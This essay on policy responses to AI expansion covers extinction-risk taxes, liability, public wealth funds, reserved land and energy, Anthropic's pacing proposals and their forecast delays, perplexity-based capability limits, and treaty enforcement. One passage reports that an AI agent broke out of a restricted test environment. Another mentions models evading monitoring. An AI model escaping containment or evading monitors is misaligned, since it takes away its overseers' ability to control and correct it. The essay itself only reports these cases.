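Setting a tax equal to the expected harm is close to impossible for an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, and the government values a life at $10 million, a little less than US regulators do. The expected harm is $83 trillion, not far below the world's yearly output, so the tax would amount to a ban. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the tax is $830 billion, which a few of the largest technology companies could conceivably pay. The right tax therefore depends on a probability that nobody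 can measure. Governments usually correct a pollution tax by watching the damage and adjusting the rate, but with an extinction debt, the damage appears only after it is too late for a new rate to help, and the revenue cannot undo it.

Making companies liable for harm has a similar weakness, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants AI companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This kind of liability also fits the side-effects model badly, because each company in Critch's production web could take reasonable care, buy its land lawfully and still contribute to the disaster.

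A tax also requires a state that can collect it. In 1717 the Mughal emperor let the English East India Company trade in Bengal free of customs duties for a small yearly payment. The company's traders abused the exemption, and Bengal's rulers tried and failed to stop them. By 1765 the company had defeated them in two wars and obtained from a later emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes itself. Britain eventually brought the company under control through a series of laws, starting in 1773, and took over its territories in 1858. Parliament could do this because the company depended on Britain for its charter and later for loans. AI companies that needed nothing from any government would be in a position more like the company's in Bengal.

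### Land, energy and income reserved for people

For protecting people from being outbid, how the government uses the revenue from a tax on AI systems matters far more than how strongly the tax discourages purchases. In the earlier bidding example, humans need 5% of the land supply. If the tax only discouraged AI systems from buying land, it would have to be about 180% in year 10 and about 9,000% in year 15 to keep humans at that level. If the government gave the revenue to people, a 5% tax on AI spending would be enough in every year, as would a 5% share for human owners.

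Several American proposals aim to provide this kind of income, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from owning AI capital. These plans would protect Americans, but people elsewhere would still have to compete with AI systems and with Americans who had more to spend.

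In the bidding example, prices rise so fast that a fixed payment covering everyone's needs at first would buy less than 2% of them a decade later. The payment has to rise with the price of food and energy, or people have to receive food and energy directly.

Even a successful payment program depends on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Politicians have fought over its size ever since, though Alaskans can at least vote for the officials who decide it.

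Reserving land for humans avoids the problem of prices, but governments have broken such promises. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that set aside the Black Hills for the Lakota and other Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and they have not got it back.

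A right to sell can weaken a reservation too. From 1887 the US government divided much of the tribes' shared land into individual plots, which the owners could eventually sell, and opened much of the rest to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Some owners sold because they were poor or owed taxes, and others lost land through fraud. This history supports Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of banning the sale of land that people need, though a ban would also prevent sales that would benefit the seller.

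Energy is easier to reserve for people through limited measures. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can make large new users such as data centres cut their consumption in an emergency, which leaves more power for homes. A stronger measure would guarantee households a fixed amount of power at all times, at a price they could afford.

Reserved farmland would need to cover at least the 12% of land that people use for crops. That might feed everyone as long as the weather and air stayed much as they are now. Reserving land doesn't keep out heat or poisoned rain, so it protects people only if activity outside the reserve is also limited.

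### Slowing the race between developers

The most active efforts in 2026 concern how fast companies improve AI. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for customers and investment is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, so its rivals had some reason to be suspicious of a call to slow down.

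In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

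Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run may barely delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of two to three days, estimated with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic postponed only a training run and continued its research. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the postponement.

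Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day period. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their results are not independent of his. The table's first two columns of delays are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

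| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The wait barely slows researchers because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not.

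Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and pause that research while the United States seeks an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would use up its lead before the work was done. If Amodei is right that good choices can make the risks very small without waiting that long, an American slowdown might be enough.

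On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A shared rule is meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and it says the pause put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

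The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. In comments collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an employee of the AI evaluator METR thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of AI's progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

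In a November article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on AI models based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

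Companies could also change their training to worsen the figure without weakening the model. A limit that covered only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

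### Agreements about expansion itself

None of these proposals caps the energy or land that AI systems use. A limit on perplexity applies to each model, so a company could run a billion copies of a model that just meets the limit. Critch and Tsimerman's robots could cover the world's farmland with solar panels without being especially clever, as long as there were enough of them. Even a limit on computing power for research would still let companies use the remaining chips to serve customers, which would cause most of the expansion.

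Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment for each new frontier model and let the government block any that present an unacceptable risk. Inspectors could approve every model and still miss harm caused by the models' combined effects.

Pacing could help indirectly. More careful training might produce AI systems that respect limits, and a delay gives governments time to set those limits, though not much. If energy use doubled every year, a 126-day delay would mean that waste heat caused serious warming in about 6.9 years instead of about 6.6.

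An agreement to limit expansion would need fast inspections. If ten equally large AI systems promised to stop growing and one secretly continued, it would take 74 years to outgrow the other nine combined at 3% growth a year, but only a little over three years if it doubled every year. After that, the others may be unable to punish it. In one way, this agreement would be easier to police than a limit on intelligence, because satellites can detect solar farms, power stations and the heat they give off, while a company can change how it trains a model without anyone outside noticing.

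Punishing those who exceed a limit on AI is harder to arrange. The treaty that protected the ozone layer restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to sign. The equivalent for AI would be to refuse chips, and the machines that make them, to anyone who exceeded the limit. A few governments could do this now, because ASML is the only seller of the most advanced of those machines. The threat would no longer work once AI systems could build the machines themselves.
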